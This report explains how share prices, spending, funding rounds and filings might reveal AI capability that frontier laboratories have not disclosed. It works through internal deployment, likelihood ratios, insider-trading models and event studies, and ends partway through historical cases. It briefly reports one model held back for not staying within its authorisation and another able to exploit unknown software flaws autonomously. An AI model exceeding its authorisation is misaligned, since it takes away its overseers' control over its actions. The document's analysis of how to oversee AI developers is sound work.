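# Inferring Hidden Frontier AI Capability from Financial Markets and Investor Disclosures

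## What can be hidden and how money might show it

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, usually use a new model internally before outsiders can. Inferring hidden capability from financial evidence means using share prices, spending, funding rounds and company filings to estimate whether such a laboratory has more capable AI than the public knows about.

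A company's best internal model can be far more capable than the models the public knows about. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The strongest model in the company's latest public risk assessment was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the new model's test results, described "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, and an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. While a company keeps such a model private, it goes on buying chips, paying staff and dealing with investors, and its managers make those decisions knowing things the public doesn't.

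*Hidden capability* means what a laboratory's AI systems can do that the public does not yet know. A capability can be public even if the model is not released. Anthropic chose not to offer Mythos Preview for general use, but the abilities it described in April were no longer hidden. A capability can also be partly hidden. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* refers to leaked information that placed Mythos Preview in a new tier above the Opus models. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's August 2026 assessment acknowledged two internal models, one of them "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (a later model in the Mythos line). Readers learn from this that the model exists and roughly where it ranks, but not specifically what it can do.

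*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Researchers disagree about exactly what the term covers. The usual definition, from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), includes only systems available solely to the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that customers can buy, because these may still be writing training code or running evaluations inside the laboratory. The broader definition is sensible for safety regulation, but the narrower one is more useful for financial inference, because once a model is on public sale, only its maker's use of it is hidden. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also distinguishes internal deployment from development, the stage at which a tool exists but nobody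 yet relies on it.

The same paper gives a reason for looking at money. Under one US federal scheme it examines, regulators could demand a developer's code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and purely internal systems "generate no signals".

### A model, a faster laboratory or a secret training run

A laboratory nearly always has something the public has not seen. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that staff apparently used before release, and adds that some models may only ever be used internally. An outsider therefore needs a narrower claim that specifies a size and a date. Three such claims should be distinguished, because the evidence for each would appear in different places.

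A laboratory may have a finished model it has not released. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. Investors care about a finished model mainly for the sales it will bring, so the company's plans for it matter as much as its capability. Revenue forecasts should rise if the model goes on sale next month, but an equally capable model may earn very little if the company thinks it too dangerous to sell.

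A laboratory could also hide that its research has sped up because its own AI is doing part of the work. This is hard to establish even with full access. Technical staff surveyed by Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because promising ideas still need compute (chips, data centres and power) to test them at scale. It thought that doubling the pace this way would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger. Several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution on its own turned out to be overstated. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had based its judgement of the earlier Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A share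 price is unlikely to measure such a speed-up more precisely than a survey of this kind.

Charnock and colleagues identify a sign of faster research that an accountant could in principle measure, a shift of compute and staff from serving customers to internal use. They recommend that laboratories disclose this shift. Without that disclosure, an outsider who sees only the total compute bill cannot tell whether a laboratory has moved its chips to automated research or found more customers.

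The last claim is that the laboratory, or some other body, is secretly running a large training effort. The evidence here is physical and sets firmer limits on what can be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments might verify agreements on AI, traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which would limit the largest hidden cluster to roughly a million chips at most. According to the study, concealing a facility equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be difficult but not impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of that many H100s at about 130 megawatts, enough that electricity grid analysts might notice.

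Those figures limit how much could be built in secret, but not what could be done secretly in known buildings, since a laboratory can quietly train a model in a data centre whose address is public. A large effort also doesn't guarantee a large result, because training runs can disappoint.

### From the laboratory to the record

Financial evidence of any of these reaches an outsider only through people. A capability has to exist, and some people have to learn of it. Their knowledge has to change a decision, such as how much compute to buy, what price to accept in a funding round, whether to trade, or how to word a filing. The decision then has to leave a record, and the outsider has to read that record correctly. The inference can fail at any step.

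Insiders can miss a capability in their own work. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck recalls that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. Insiders can also overestimate a capability, as with the research contributions that turned out to be smaller when Anthropic checked them. In both cases the money follows what insiders believe, so an outsider who infers those beliefs perfectly from the money will still repeat the insiders' error.

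Knowledge also spreads unevenly inside a company. Buck thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive, which still leaves a good deal that most staff never see. But rumours cross between companies, and a laboratory may share information with outsiders itself, as Anthropic did when it gave external pilot users early versions of Mythos Preview. Buck guesses that inside information is about as useful as two and a half months of foresight, though he is unsure and was rating its usefulness for safety research, not trading. A lead that short would make secrets hard to find in company accounts. Listed companies report every three months, so a secret that lasts ten weeks may be public before the first accounts that could reflect it. Buck expects insiders' lead to grow if one company's AI begins to speed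 up its research enough that the company no longer feels pressed to release its models.

Even people who know about a hidden advance may make the same decisions they would have made without it. A laboratory that expects demand to grow, for example, will order as many chips as it can get whether or not it has made a breakthrough. Law and contract also prevent some of the most revealing decisions, such as an employee buying shares because of what he saw at work. The direction of the effect is uncertain too, because a hidden advance might require more compute to serve a model in high demand, or less if it halves the compute needed for the same results.

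The decision must then leave a trace that outsiders can find. A private company need not publish accounts, and a very large company's published totals can hide the cost of a training run. Even a visible trace may have other explanations, such as cheap capital, a competitor's launch or a tax deadline. Outsiders may also be tempted to search many records after a model has appeared and keep the one that seems to have predicted it.

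### How much a signal should change an estimate

A *signal* is an observable financial fact whose probability depends on whether a hidden capability exists. Its strength is measured by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the capability exists than if it doesn't.

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has a model well beyond anything public, which is odds of 1 to 9. The outsider then sees a signal that is three times as likely if the laboratory has such a model as if it doesn't. The odds become 3 to 9, and the probability rises to 25%.

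Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 laboratories in this position, 10 have the hidden model and 90 do not. If the signal appears at 6 of the 10 and at 18 of the 90, then 6 of the 24 laboratories showing it have the model, or 25%. Among the 76 laboratories where the signal does not appear, only 4 have the model, or about 5%, so an observer has to count missing signals as evidence too.

A signal that is equally likely whether or not a laboratory has a hidden model has a ratio of 1 and leaves the 10% at 10%, however large the sum involved. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue had just risen 47% in a quarter, and a laboratory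 with sales like that might sign the same contracts without a hidden model. If it would, an outsider learns nothing about hidden capability from the $895.4 billion, and would learn far more from $10 million spent on something that only a hidden model could explain.

The likelihood ratio also shows how evidence weakens over a long chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden capability raises the chance of a large compute order from 50% to 80%, a ratio of 1.6, and that an order raises the chance of a visible jump in a supplier's accounts from 20% to 50%, a ratio of 2.5. The jump is then 44% likely if the capability exists and 35% likely if it does not. The ratio for the whole chain is only 1.26, so seeing the jump raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to 12%. As long as the capability affects the accounts only through the order, the ratio for the whole chain cannot exceed the smaller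 of the two ratios.

Several signals together can provide stronger evidence than one. Two signals with a likelihood ratio of 3 each multiply to 9, which raises a 10% probability to 50%, provided that each is just as informative once the other is known. That condition often fails. A chip maker's sales and a cloud provider's spending forecast may both reflect the same order, and an outsider who multiplies their ratios counts it twice. Estimating the ratios is a harder problem, because there are few frontier laboratories and few secrets that later came out, so a ratio of 3 is a judgement rather than a measured frequency.

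### Inputs, beliefs and statements

Some financial signals are evidence of the inputs to building a model, such as compute, staff and money. These inputs are so expensive that a company is unlikely to buy them just for show. An outsider can therefore use them to infer what a laboratory could attempt, but they are poor evidence of what it has achieved.

Share prices and private valuations are evidence of what people with money at stake expect. Of the three kinds of evidence, only this one could reveal information the company never meant to release, and only if someone who knows it, or has guessed well, takes part in setting the price. Prices also change with interest rates, competitors and investor mood, and a stable price may mean either that there is no secret or that the secret has been kept.

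Filings and investor presentations can name a capability outright, which an invoice cannot, but the company picks the words and often has a reason to slant them. Charnock and colleagues, writing about safety reports, concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outside party can check, though they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can be held against the company later. A company addressing people who may buy its shares has the opposite motive, to make its technology sound better than it is. Independent checks exist but depend on the companies' consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, on terms that let any company withdraw without announcement and redact non-public information about itself.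 METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions did not matter to its conclusions about risk, but an investor might have had different questions.

An outsider's access to these kinds of evidence depends on who owns the laboratory. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company with a share price every trading day and full accounts every quarter. Both also reflect Alphabet's advertising and cloud businesses, and DeepMind's secrets account for only a small part of their movements. The signal is even weaker when a listed company owns only a stake in the laboratory. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its offering price, according to The Tech Portal. If news made Anthropic 10% more valuable, a $100 billion stake would gain $10 billion. For a shareholder worth $2 trillion, that is a 0.5% gain, well within an ordinary day's share price movement.

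Anthropic itself is now a listed laboratory, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its share price reflects investors' view of a single business, and its prospectus, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, discloses commitments that were previously private. But to judge whether a share has moved unusually, an analyst needs a record of how it usually moves, and Anthropic's shares have hardly any trading history.

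OpenAI remains private. According to Bloomberg, it was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a public listing until the following year. Its investors may learn a great deal about unreleased models before they agree on a price, perhaps more than any shareholder of Alphabet does, but the public sees that price only occasionally and learns little of the reasoning behind it. Much of the evidence on such a company's inputs has to come from the accounts of the listed firms that sell it chips and data centres.

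## How private knowledge gets into a share price

Private knowledge gets into a share price through trading. Suppose a share trades at $100 and one investor learns that it is worth $110, so she buys. The dealers who sell to her don't know why demand has risen, but they know that some buyers are better informed than they are, so they raise the price to protect themselves. As she keeps buying, the price moves towards $110, and other people can learn from it even though she has told nobody.

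Economists call a market efficient when its prices at each moment incorporate all available information about future values. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* attributes this definition to Fama, who proposed it in 1970. The strength of the claim depends on which information it covers, and Fama defined three forms, which Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* lists. In a weak-form efficient market, nobody can predict future returns from past ones. In a semi-strong-form market, prices also incorporate all public information, such as company accounts and news reports. In a strong-form market, they incorporate private information too.

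An outsider could reliably detect a hidden capability from a share price only in a strong-form efficient market, where prices reflect private as well as public information. In a semi-strong market, the price can correctly reflect every public fact about a laboratory and still be far from what the laboratory is worth.

### Why prices cannot contain everything

The strong form of the efficient market hypothesis contradicts itself when information costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already contained all information, nobody could profit from research, so people would stop paying for it. But if nobody did any research, prices would contain none of its results, and the first person to pay for some would make money, so neither situation can last.

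Their model settles somewhere in between. Part of a share's future payoff is knowable to any trader who pays a fee, and the rest is unknowable. Traders who don't pay try to work out from the price what the others have found, but they can't do so exactly, because the supply of shares also varies at random. Traders go on paying for research until its advantage only just covers its cost. At that point,

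share of the knowable part revealed by the price = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where c is the cost of the research, a is how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by the variance of the unknowable part. (The "share" is the squared correlation between the price and the knowable part.) If n is 1 and a times c is 0.1, the price reveals about 78% of what research could uncover. If the research costs three times as much, the figure falls to about 18%. Once a times c passes roughly 0.35, nobody pays and the price reveals nothing.

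A laboratory's best internal model is expensive for outside investors to research, because few people know what it can do and their employer has strong reasons to keep them quiet. The theoretical model therefore predicts that outside research will bring little of this kind of information into the share price. Employees, however, learn it at no cost through their work.

### How much one informed trader gives away

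Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled a single insider who knows exactly what a share is worth. The insider trades alongside *noise traders*, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, and *market makers*, who set the price and take the other side of every order. The market makers see only the total number of shares that everyone else wants to buy or sell. They set the price by the rule

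p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the price before trading, the market's best estimate of the share's value, and p is the price afterwards. The insider buys x shares and the noise traders together buy u, with negative numbers for sales. The price impact, λ (lambda), is how many dollars the price rises for each extra share bought. It equals σᵥ/(2σᵤ), where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the share's true value around p₀ and σᵤ is the standard deviation of noise trading. Each order therefore moves the price more when the market is more uncertain about the share's true value, and less when there is more noise trading.

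The insider knows that her buying raises the price she pays, so she buys less than she otherwise would. If the true value is v, her most profitable order is (v − p₀) × σᵤ/σᵥ.

If a share is priced at $100, with σᵥ at $10 and σᵤ at 100,000 shares, each share of net buying raises the price by $0.00005, or $1 for every 20,000 shares. An insider who knows the share is worth $110 buys 100,000. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, the price rises to $105, which reflects half of the $10 difference after one round. In general, one round of trading in Kyle's model halves the variance of the share's value given what the market knows, whatever the amount of noise trading.

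A price of $105 reflects half of the $10 secret, but it gives an outsider only weak evidence that a secret exists. With no secret, the price would also reach $105 if noise traders happened to buy 100,000 shares. A total order of that size is only about 1.65 times as likely with the secret as without it, so an outsider who initially put the probability of a secret at 10% should raise it to about 15%.

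More rounds of trading bring more of the insider's knowledge into the price. In Kyle's model, as trading becomes continuous, the price absorbs her knowledge gradually and reflects all of it by the time trading ends. But the price follows a random walk with constant volatility throughout, so no sudden jump gives her away. The model also sets a fixed end to trading, so she has a deadline. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* examines the case where nobody knows when the announcement will come. The insider then has no reason to hurry, and it is unclear whether she ever reveals everything. That is closer to the situation of a laboratory that hasn't decided whether to release an AI model.

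In Kyle's model, the amount of noise trading doesn't affect how informative prices are. If noise trading doubles, the insider doubles her orders and earns twice as much, but the price still contains the same amount of information. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* conclude that inside information is worth more in a widely held, frequently traded stock, "at least, prior to apprehension". If an insider kept her orders small for fear of being caught, the price in a busy market would contain less of her information than the model predicts.

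### How an event study measures an unusual return

An *event study* estimates how a share would have moved anyway, so that an analyst can decide whether its actual movement was unusual. The standard reference is MacKinlay (1997), *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*. The method has four steps.

The analyst chooses an *event window*, the days on which the news might have affected the price, and an earlier *estimation window* that doesn't overlap it. According to EventStudyTools' *Event Study Application Blueprint*, MacKinlay's example uses 250 days for estimation and 41 for the event, and results change little once the estimation window exceeds about 100 days.

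The analyst then uses the estimation window to fit the *market model*, a straight line relating the share's return to the market's:

expected return = α + β × market return

The slope, β, is how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market doesn't move. The *abnormal return* on any day in the event window is the part the line doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

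Finally, the analyst divides the abnormal return by the standard deviation of the unexplained returns in the estimation window. Chance alone would produce a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty. For a window of several days, the analyst divides the sum of the abnormal returns by the daily standard deviation times the square root of the number of days.

Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the unexplained returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%. On a day when the market rises 1% and the share rises 4%, the expected return is 1.2% and the abnormal return is 2.8%. Dividing by 1.5% gives 1.87, which narrowly fails the test.

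MacKinlay's method assumes that prices respond to an event at once, and it works best when the analyst knows the event's date. A hidden capability has no public date, so the analyst has to use a long window to catch trading that may have begun at any time. Each extra day adds more price movement unrelated to the capability.

### The same secret in a large and a small company

How much this matters depends on the company's size. A secret worth $50 billion is 1.25% of the value of a $4 trillion company and 25% of the value of a $200 billion one. The table assumes that both companies' abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day and that the secret's full value enters the share price, either in one day or gradually over 30 trading days. Thirty trading days is roughly the six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement.

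| | $4 trillion company | $200 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion as a share of company value | 1.25% | 25% |
| Size in standard deviations, over one day | 0.8 | 16.7 |
| Size in standard deviations, over 30 days | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| Smallest secret that reaches 1.96, over one day | $118 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Smallest secret that reaches 1.96, over 30 days | $644 billion | $32 billion |

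For the larger company, an event study could not detect the $50 billion secret even if all of it reached the share price on one known day. If it reached the price over six weeks, the secret would have to be worth more than $600 billion to be detectable, and the test would still miss it about half the time, because unrelated news is as likely to push the price down as up.

A secret is much easier to detect in the smaller company's share price, but the table overstates the advantage. Smaller companies' shares usually move more from day to day. If the daily movement is 3% instead of 1.5%, the effect of the same secret over 30 days is only 1.5 standard deviations, which fails the test. Even at 1.5%, it fails if only half the effect reaches the price.

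The $50 billion counts only the part of the capability's value that investors did not already expect. If they already think a breakthrough fairly likely, the price includes some of its value before anyone trades on the secret. Anthropic's value passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so even for a listed laboratory, a $50 billion surprise is only 2.5%. This is one reason to look at small suppliers with a single line of business, such as the lithium producer that the economist Armen Alchian picked out when he used share prices to look for the secret material in the hydrogen bomb.

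### Large moves with no news behind them

A share price may move unusually for no reason anyone can find. With about 250 trading days in a year, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag 12 or 13 days a year for a company with no secret. An analyst who watches 20 such companies would get about 250 false alarms a year.

The evidence from real markets is worse than that arithmetic suggests. In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1988), Cutler, Poterba and Summers tried to match movements in the US stock market to news. Economic news, such as changes in industrial production, inflation and interest rates, explained no more than about a third of the variation in returns. They then looked at 49 major political and military events between 1941 and 1987, choosing ones the *New York Times* had reported as affecting the market. The market moved by 1.46% on average on those days, up or down, against 0.56%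 on all days. The difference is real but too small for such events to explain the rest of the variation.

They also took the 50 largest daily market moves since 1946 and looked up how the newspaper had explained them. Some had an obvious cause, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack. For most of the others, the press cited news that wasn't especially important. When the market fell 6.7% on 3 September 1946, the newspaper reported that there was "no basic reason for the assault on prices".

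Cutler and colleagues doubt that traders on such days knew something the newspapers didn't. They concede that the idea can't be disproved, but argue that news big enough to move the whole market would almost surely leave traces in statistics or press reports. They suggest that investors may instead be reinterpreting old information. Many investors may also treat the price itself as a guide to value, in which case a small change in demand can move the price a long way.

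An event study subtracts the market's overall movement, so an unexplained fall in the whole index won't by itself create a false alarm about one company. But individual prices also move without explanation. Economists have drawn two different lessons from a study of orange juice futures by the economist Richard Roll. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) cites it as evidence that these prices predicted the weather better than the US National Weather Service did. Cutler and colleagues cite it because weather news explained only a small share of the price's movements. Both can be true, because a price can contain information that is available nowhere else while most of its daily movement has nothing to do with that information.

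### An oil company before insider-trading law

The insider in Kyle's model can trade freely, as real insiders could in the United States in the early 1920s. *The Value of Cronyism* (Fohlin and Teodorescu, 2019) uses the Teapot Dome scandal to study what happened to prices. Harry Sinclair, head of Sinclair Consolidated Oil, bribed the Secretary of the Interior for exclusive rights to a naval oil reserve. The two men outlined the lease at a private meeting on 3 February 1922, and the public learned of it from the *Wall Street Journal* on 14 April, about two weeks before the company had planned to announce it.

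Between the meeting and the day before the report, Sinclair's shares rose 48%, from $19.88 to $29.38, while the Dow Jones index rose 14% and a group of rival oil companies rose 13%. Weekly trading in Sinclair rose from 19,300 shares in early February to 96,000 in early March. When the news came out, the shares had a statistically significant abnormal return of about 11.6% in a week. If we simply subtract the index's rise from Sinclair's, roughly three-quarters of the total gain came before publication.

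Fohlin and Teodorescu conclude that insiders' buying had already put most of the news into the price, and that this market was closer to strong-form efficiency than today's. They think insiders held back from buying more because a sudden spike could have drawn attention to the bribe.

The early rise is weaker evidence than the jump on publication. The study has no record of who bought the shares in those weeks, and its estimate of insiders' gains assumes that the largest shareholders knew about the lease and kept the same holdings all year. In the week of the secret meeting, the abnormal return was almost exactly zero. Sinclair's shares were also volatile. The regression implies a standard error of about 4.6% a week, or about 15% over the ten weeks, so the excess rise was only about two standard deviations. An analyst in March 1922 who knew nothing of the lease could have found the price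 and rising volume suspicious but would have had no proof.

Such an analyst would have less to go on now. US law limits trading by insiders on what they know, so to the extent that they obey it, the market loses its best-informed buyers, including laboratory staff. Private knowledge can then reach the price only through illegal trading, leaks, and outsiders who have worked something out for themselves. More of the price change should therefore come after the announcement. Fohlin and Teodorescu cite studies of modern earnings reports that interpret large reactions after publication in this way.

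A share price can be much weaker evidence of a secret if insiders rarely trade on what they know. In the earlier example, a price of $105 was 1.65 times as likely with a secret as without one, because an insider was certain to trade on it. If an insider trades on only one such secret in ten, and otherwise behaves the same way, the ratio falls to about 1.07, and the price raises an outsider's estimate of the chance of a secret from 10% to only 10.6%.

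### When authorities act on the price

A regulator that doesn't know which laboratory to investigate might watch share prices and step in when one rises without explanation, but traders would anticipate this, and prices would reflect the intervention they expect. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives a banking example. Suppose investors think a bank is worth $5 a share on its own and $10 with a government rescue. If they expect a rescue, the price is $10, and the regulator can't tell from it whether the bank is healthy or investors are counting on a rescue.

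The same thing could happen with a hidden capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory is worth $200 billion without a secret model and $250 billion with one, and that a regulator who discovered the model would restrict its sale and remove the extra $50 billion. If the price rose to $250 billion, the regulator would act and the shares would be worth only $200 billion, so nobody should pay more than that. But if the price stayed at $200 billion, the regulator would not act, and the shares would be underpriced. Neither price can last, and a regulator with no other source of information can't use the price to find the model.

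Bond and colleagues found that an authority can interpret a share price correctly if its own information is fairly precise. With moderately precise information, it may intervene too often or too rarely, and with poor information it can't learn what it needs from the price. Share prices would therefore be most useful to regulators who already had some access to the laboratories.

That analysis assumes that traders collectively know the truth already. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) examines whether they would still trade on what they know if they expected the authority to act. The answer depends on whether the action narrows the gap between strong and weak companies, as a bank rescue does, or widens it, as closing a weak bank does. Restricting the laboratory with the best secret model would narrow the gap.

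When an authority uses its own information to narrow the gap, it reduces traders' risk by partly offsetting whatever they got wrong about the company. They can then bet more heavily on what they know, which makes the price more informative. If the authority relies on the price instead, traders lose that protection and bet less, so the price becomes less informative. Bond and Goldstein conclude that the authority often does better by committing in advance to give the price less weight than seems justified. When the action widens the gap, relying on the price makes it more informative.

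The two papers also differ on remedies. Bond and colleagues suggest that the authority could publish its own information, watch several securities at once, or set up a prediction market in which people bet on whether it will intervene. Bond and Goldstein find that publishing what the authority knows about a company can make prices less informative, because traders gain less from their own research. They find that publishing its policy goals helps, but that adding more securities sometimes makes matters worse.

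Managers can cause a similar distortion by learning from their company's share price. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *Feedback Effects*, argue that this learning discourages investors from trading on bad news in particular. An investor who sells because a project is failing may lose money if the falling price prompts managers to fix or abandon the project. A secret success at a laboratory may therefore be more likely to affect the share price than a failed training run.

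An official rule based on prices would also invite manipulation, which *Market Based Mechanisms* (2021) lists among the weaknesses of such policies. A competitor might buy a laboratory's shares hoping to trigger an investigation. Private analysts who only watch the price don't create these problems unless an authority acts on what they publish.

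## Three earlier cases of secrets inferred from share prices

In the winter of 1953–54, Armen Alchian used share prices to work out what fuel the United States planned to put in its new hydrogen bomb. Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Economists have since looked for secrets in share price movements after the *Challenger* space shuttle accident of 1986 and around coups that the US and its allies secretly authorised during the Cold War. In all three cases the secret later came out, so we can check how much of it the prices reflected and whether anyone could have inferred it from them at the time.

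### Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

RAND's economists knew that the government was developing a hydrogen bomb, but the engineers and physicists wouldn't tell them what was in it. In an interview reproduced in Lawrence University's *Special EconTea*, Alchian, one of the economists, lists the candidates as thorium, thallium, beryllium "and something else". He asked his colleague Herman Kahn, who refused to answer, so he went to the RAND library and spent about ten minutes looking up the producers of each metal in a government yearbook. He then asked the brokerage Dean Witter for the companies' share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's had climbed, while the others had barely moved.

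Alchian wrote up the result as "The Stock Market Speaks" and circulated it among his colleagues. RAND soon told him to withdraw it, and he did.

He had correctly identified the metal as lithium. On 1 March 1954, the United States carried out the Castle Bravo test, its first of a hydrogen bomb fuelled by lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). A device exploded in 1952 had used liquid deuterium, which has to be kept extremely cold. The solid fuel made it practical to build a very powerful bomb that an aircraft could carry.

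The memorandum is lost, and all that remains is Alchian's memory of it decades later, in two accounts that differ. In the interview, he said the share price rose from $2 to around $10 by about October. In a written account, he said it rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. By that account, he circulated the memorandum in January, the test followed in February, and the price then stabilised.

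### Newhard's reconstruction

Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, tried to repeat the study using old newspaper price tables. He listed the producers of nine metals, including Alchian's candidates, and checked which were publicly traded. He excluded Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because a single metal could hardly affect such large companies' share prices. That left Lithium Corporation, Beryllium Corporation, Metal Hydrides (for thorium) and American Smelting and Refining, which was also large but the only listed producer of thallium.

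Lithium Corporation's shares ended 1953 at $5.125. By 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the test, they had reached $8.875, a rise of 73% in two months. They kept rising after the test and did far better over the year than any of the others.

| | Return in March 1954 | Return over 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | 28.2% | 461% |
| Metal Hydrides | 19.6% | 62% |
| American Smelting | 14.7% | 61% |
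| Beryllium Corporation | −5.4% | 64% |
| Dow Jones index | 2.3% | 43% |

These prices show that Lithium Corporation stood out, but they don't match the story Alchian told, although Newhard concludes that they confirm his result. The shares began 1953 at $5.25 and fell to $3.50 in mid-September. Newhard's monthly returns imply that they ended November just below $6, and by the end of December they were at $5.125. They didn't reach $13 until 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test, so Alchian must have misremembered either the price or the date. He was also wrong that the price stabilised after the test, since it more than tripled by the end of the year.

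A memorandum written in January couldn't have used anything that happened in March. Most of the 461% rise came after the test, when newspapers were reporting an enormous hydrogen explosion in the Pacific. Alchian could have seen only part of Newhard's evidence, namely the recovery from September's low and whatever part of January's 48.8% rise came before he wrote.

### Whether the fuel was a secret

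The press had already named lithium as a possible bomb material. In September 1952, *Popular Science* called it "the H Bomb metal", mainly because it could be used to make tritium, a bomb ingredient. The magazine added, as pure speculation, that lithium itself might go into the bomb. On 28 January 1954, more than a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* described lithium as "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb". Anyone who bought the shares after that could have been acting on that article.

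Newhard argues that the secret was still largely intact. The fuel differed from test to test, and even the weapon designers weren't sure how well lithium would work, so he thinks only a small group of scientists knew which fuel Castle Bravo would use. That is probably right, but an investor only needed to think that the government would soon want a lot more lithium, not to know the fuel of a particular test.

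Investors also had reasons to buy that were unrelated to bombs. Manufacturers were using more lithium in greases, ceramics and air conditioning, and in November 1953 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium products had long been in short supply. On 30 November, Lithium Corporation announced profits of $113,071 for the first nine months of the year, up from $16,446 a year earlier.

Newhard points out that lithium cost less in 1954 than in 1952, so a jump in its price can't explain the shares' rise. But US production grew by 39% in 1954 and the company's sales grew by 38%. Ordinary growth of that size could explain some of the rise, but hardly a 461% return. Investors seem to have expected much larger sales later, and sales did nearly quadruple between 1954 and 1956.

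The reconstruction also leaves out two listed lithium producers. Newhard excluded American Potash because it made so many other chemicals, and Foote Mineral because it had so far produced only lithium carbonate, which went into products such as glass and batteries. Foote would have been a useful comparison, because if its shares had risen as fast as Lithium Corporation's, the cause was probably something affecting lithium as a whole. Otherwise, Lithium Corporation's own profits would be a more likely explanation.

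### What survives of Alchian's result

In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) collected daily and weekly prices for the same four companies and asked what Alchian could have seen by the end of 1953. Lithium Corporation's shares had risen a little over 20% since the start of August. That was far less than the fourfold rise Alchian remembered, but the shares still stood out from the others.

Struby used January to July 1953 to estimate the shares' normal weekly return, then added up the abnormal returns from August onwards. The total became statistically significant in mid-November and remained so until mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November. Struby concludes that Alchian had judged correctly by eye.

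The result depends heavily on the choice of dates. If the estimation period stops in June instead of July, the total is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Adjusting for the movement of the Dow leaves only one significant week, although the daily figures are less affected. If the estimate of normal returns also includes April to December 1954, the total is mostly insignificant until the end of March 1954, after the test.

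The last of these checks may be too strict. Lithium Corporation's shares rose faster and were more volatile after the test, so including those months makes the rise of late 1953 look less unusual. But the later gains and swings may also reflect news about the bomb. If so, Struby's longer sample counts part of the effect as normal price movement.

There are two more reasons for caution. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* found that the standard test is unreliable for a single company and a single event, both raising false alarms and missing real effects. Watching several companies also increases the chance of at least one false alarm, from 5% with one share to about 19% with four unrelated shares.

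The timing also allows another explanation. The abnormal returns became significant about two weeks before the company announced its profits, and Struby suggests that people who already knew the figures may have been buying. If so, the secret Alchian detected in the share price was about the company's profits.

The remaining evidence is fairly modest. Lithium Corporation's shares did better than those of the other three companies in late 1953, and much better in January. That gave someone who was sure that the fuel was one of four metals a reason to favour lithium, though they could also have found one in an old copy of *Popular Science*.

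### The *Challenger* accident

The *Challenger* case has a much clearer starting point. The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached traders eight minutes later. The main contractors were four listed companies. Rockwell built the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets.

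*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) compares the shares of four space shuttle contractors on the day Challenger exploded in January 1986. Morton Thiokol closed down 11.86%, while Lockheed lost 2.14%, Rockwell 2.48% and Martin Marietta 3.25%. Thiokol's fall was more than six standard deviations of its recent daily returns, and none of the others reached two. In June, a presidential commission found that O-ring seals in Thiokol's booster had failed in the cold.

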